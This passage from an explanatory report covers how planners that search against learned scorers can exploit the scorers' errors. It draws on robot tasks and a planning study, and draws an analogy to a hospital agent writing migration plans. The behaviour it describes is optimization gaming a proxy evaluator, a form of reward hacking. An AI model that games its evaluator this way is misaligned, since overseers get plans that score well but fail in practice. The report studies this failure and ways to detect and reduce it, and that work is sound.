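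The ensemble helped with synthetic drawer labels, where the arm moved into unfamiliar positions and the scorers rated them differently. It barely helped with human labels, where the scorers gave the same wrong answer. Agreement among evaluators is evidence of accuracy only if their errors have different causes.

The calibration in the table used the true returns, which a real robot's designers wouldn't have. When one of the researchers ranked the 100 pairs instead, and the scorer had learned from that same person's labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. The failures were partly due to ties. Both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the scorer's record on the remaining, easier pairs made it look more reliable than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the number of successful runs from 5 to all 10.

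Limiting the number of candidates is the easiest restriction, but no fixed number is safe for every evaluator. In a separate test, the planner made several noisy copies of a single action and a scorer picked one. When the scorer was trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 copies was worse than taking one at random on both the drawer and plate tasks, and on the plate task even choosing among 4 was worse. When it was trained on 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every number of copies tested.

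The most effective fix was to collect new labels on the planner's own behavior. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 drawer pairs, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting behavior. Hard search then had a return of 834 instead of 504. Combined with the cautious ensemble, it reached 975 and succeeded in all 10 runs, which beat the cloned policy and matched the result from 2,000 labels on ordinary recordings.

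The hospital could do something similar, with a plan that other hospitals have used in place of the cloned policy and the agent proposing variations on it. Before relying on the scores, staff could compare some of the agent's top-scored drafts with one another, ideally without seeing the scores. Checking whether the evaluator can tell a sound plan from a disastrous one would be a much easier test, of a kind the robots' scorers had already passed.

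### When harder search does no harm

Search sometimes improves the return. On the window task, hard search raised it from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Random variations lowered the return only slightly there, and the scorer was good enough to more than make up the loss. On the drawer task, with 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search raised the return to 948, from 899 with gentle search. With the same number of labels on the plate task, hard search lowered the return from 977 to 319. On HalfCheetah, gentle search improved the return, which fell only when the search became harder.

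Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, studied another kind of planner and found no sign that a stronger optimizer exploits its model more. A simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. One planner used the model's gradients to improve a sampled plan step by step, so it might be expected to find the model's errors efficiently. The others only sampled action sequences, but drew 128 times as many of them.

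All the planners predicted more reward than they received. With 10 steps of lookahead, each overestimated its reward by an average of 2.05 to 2.19. At longer horizons, the gradient-based planner that started from a sampled plan still didn't overestimate measurably more than the samplers did. Younger attributes the shared overestimate to how the model learned its long-term values, a method designed to reflect the better actions in the data. An overestimate that was the same for all plans wouldn't change which one the robot picks.

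Giving the samplers 128 times as many sequences also had mixed effects. On the easier task, one sampler's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, and the share of its episodes with a safety violation rose from 23% to 24%. The other sampler's return was almost unchanged, but its violation rate rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both samplers' returns rose and their violation rates barely changed.

These results count against the idea that more optimization always means more exploitation, but the setting was favorable. The model learned its long-term values only from actions in the recorded data, which avoids crediting untested actions with imaginary rewards. Each action was also only two numbers, a forward force and a turn, so even the smaller searches could cover much of what was possible. An agent that writes migration plans chooses among far more possibilities, and a larger search could keep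 reaching kinds of plans that nobody had tested the evaluator on.
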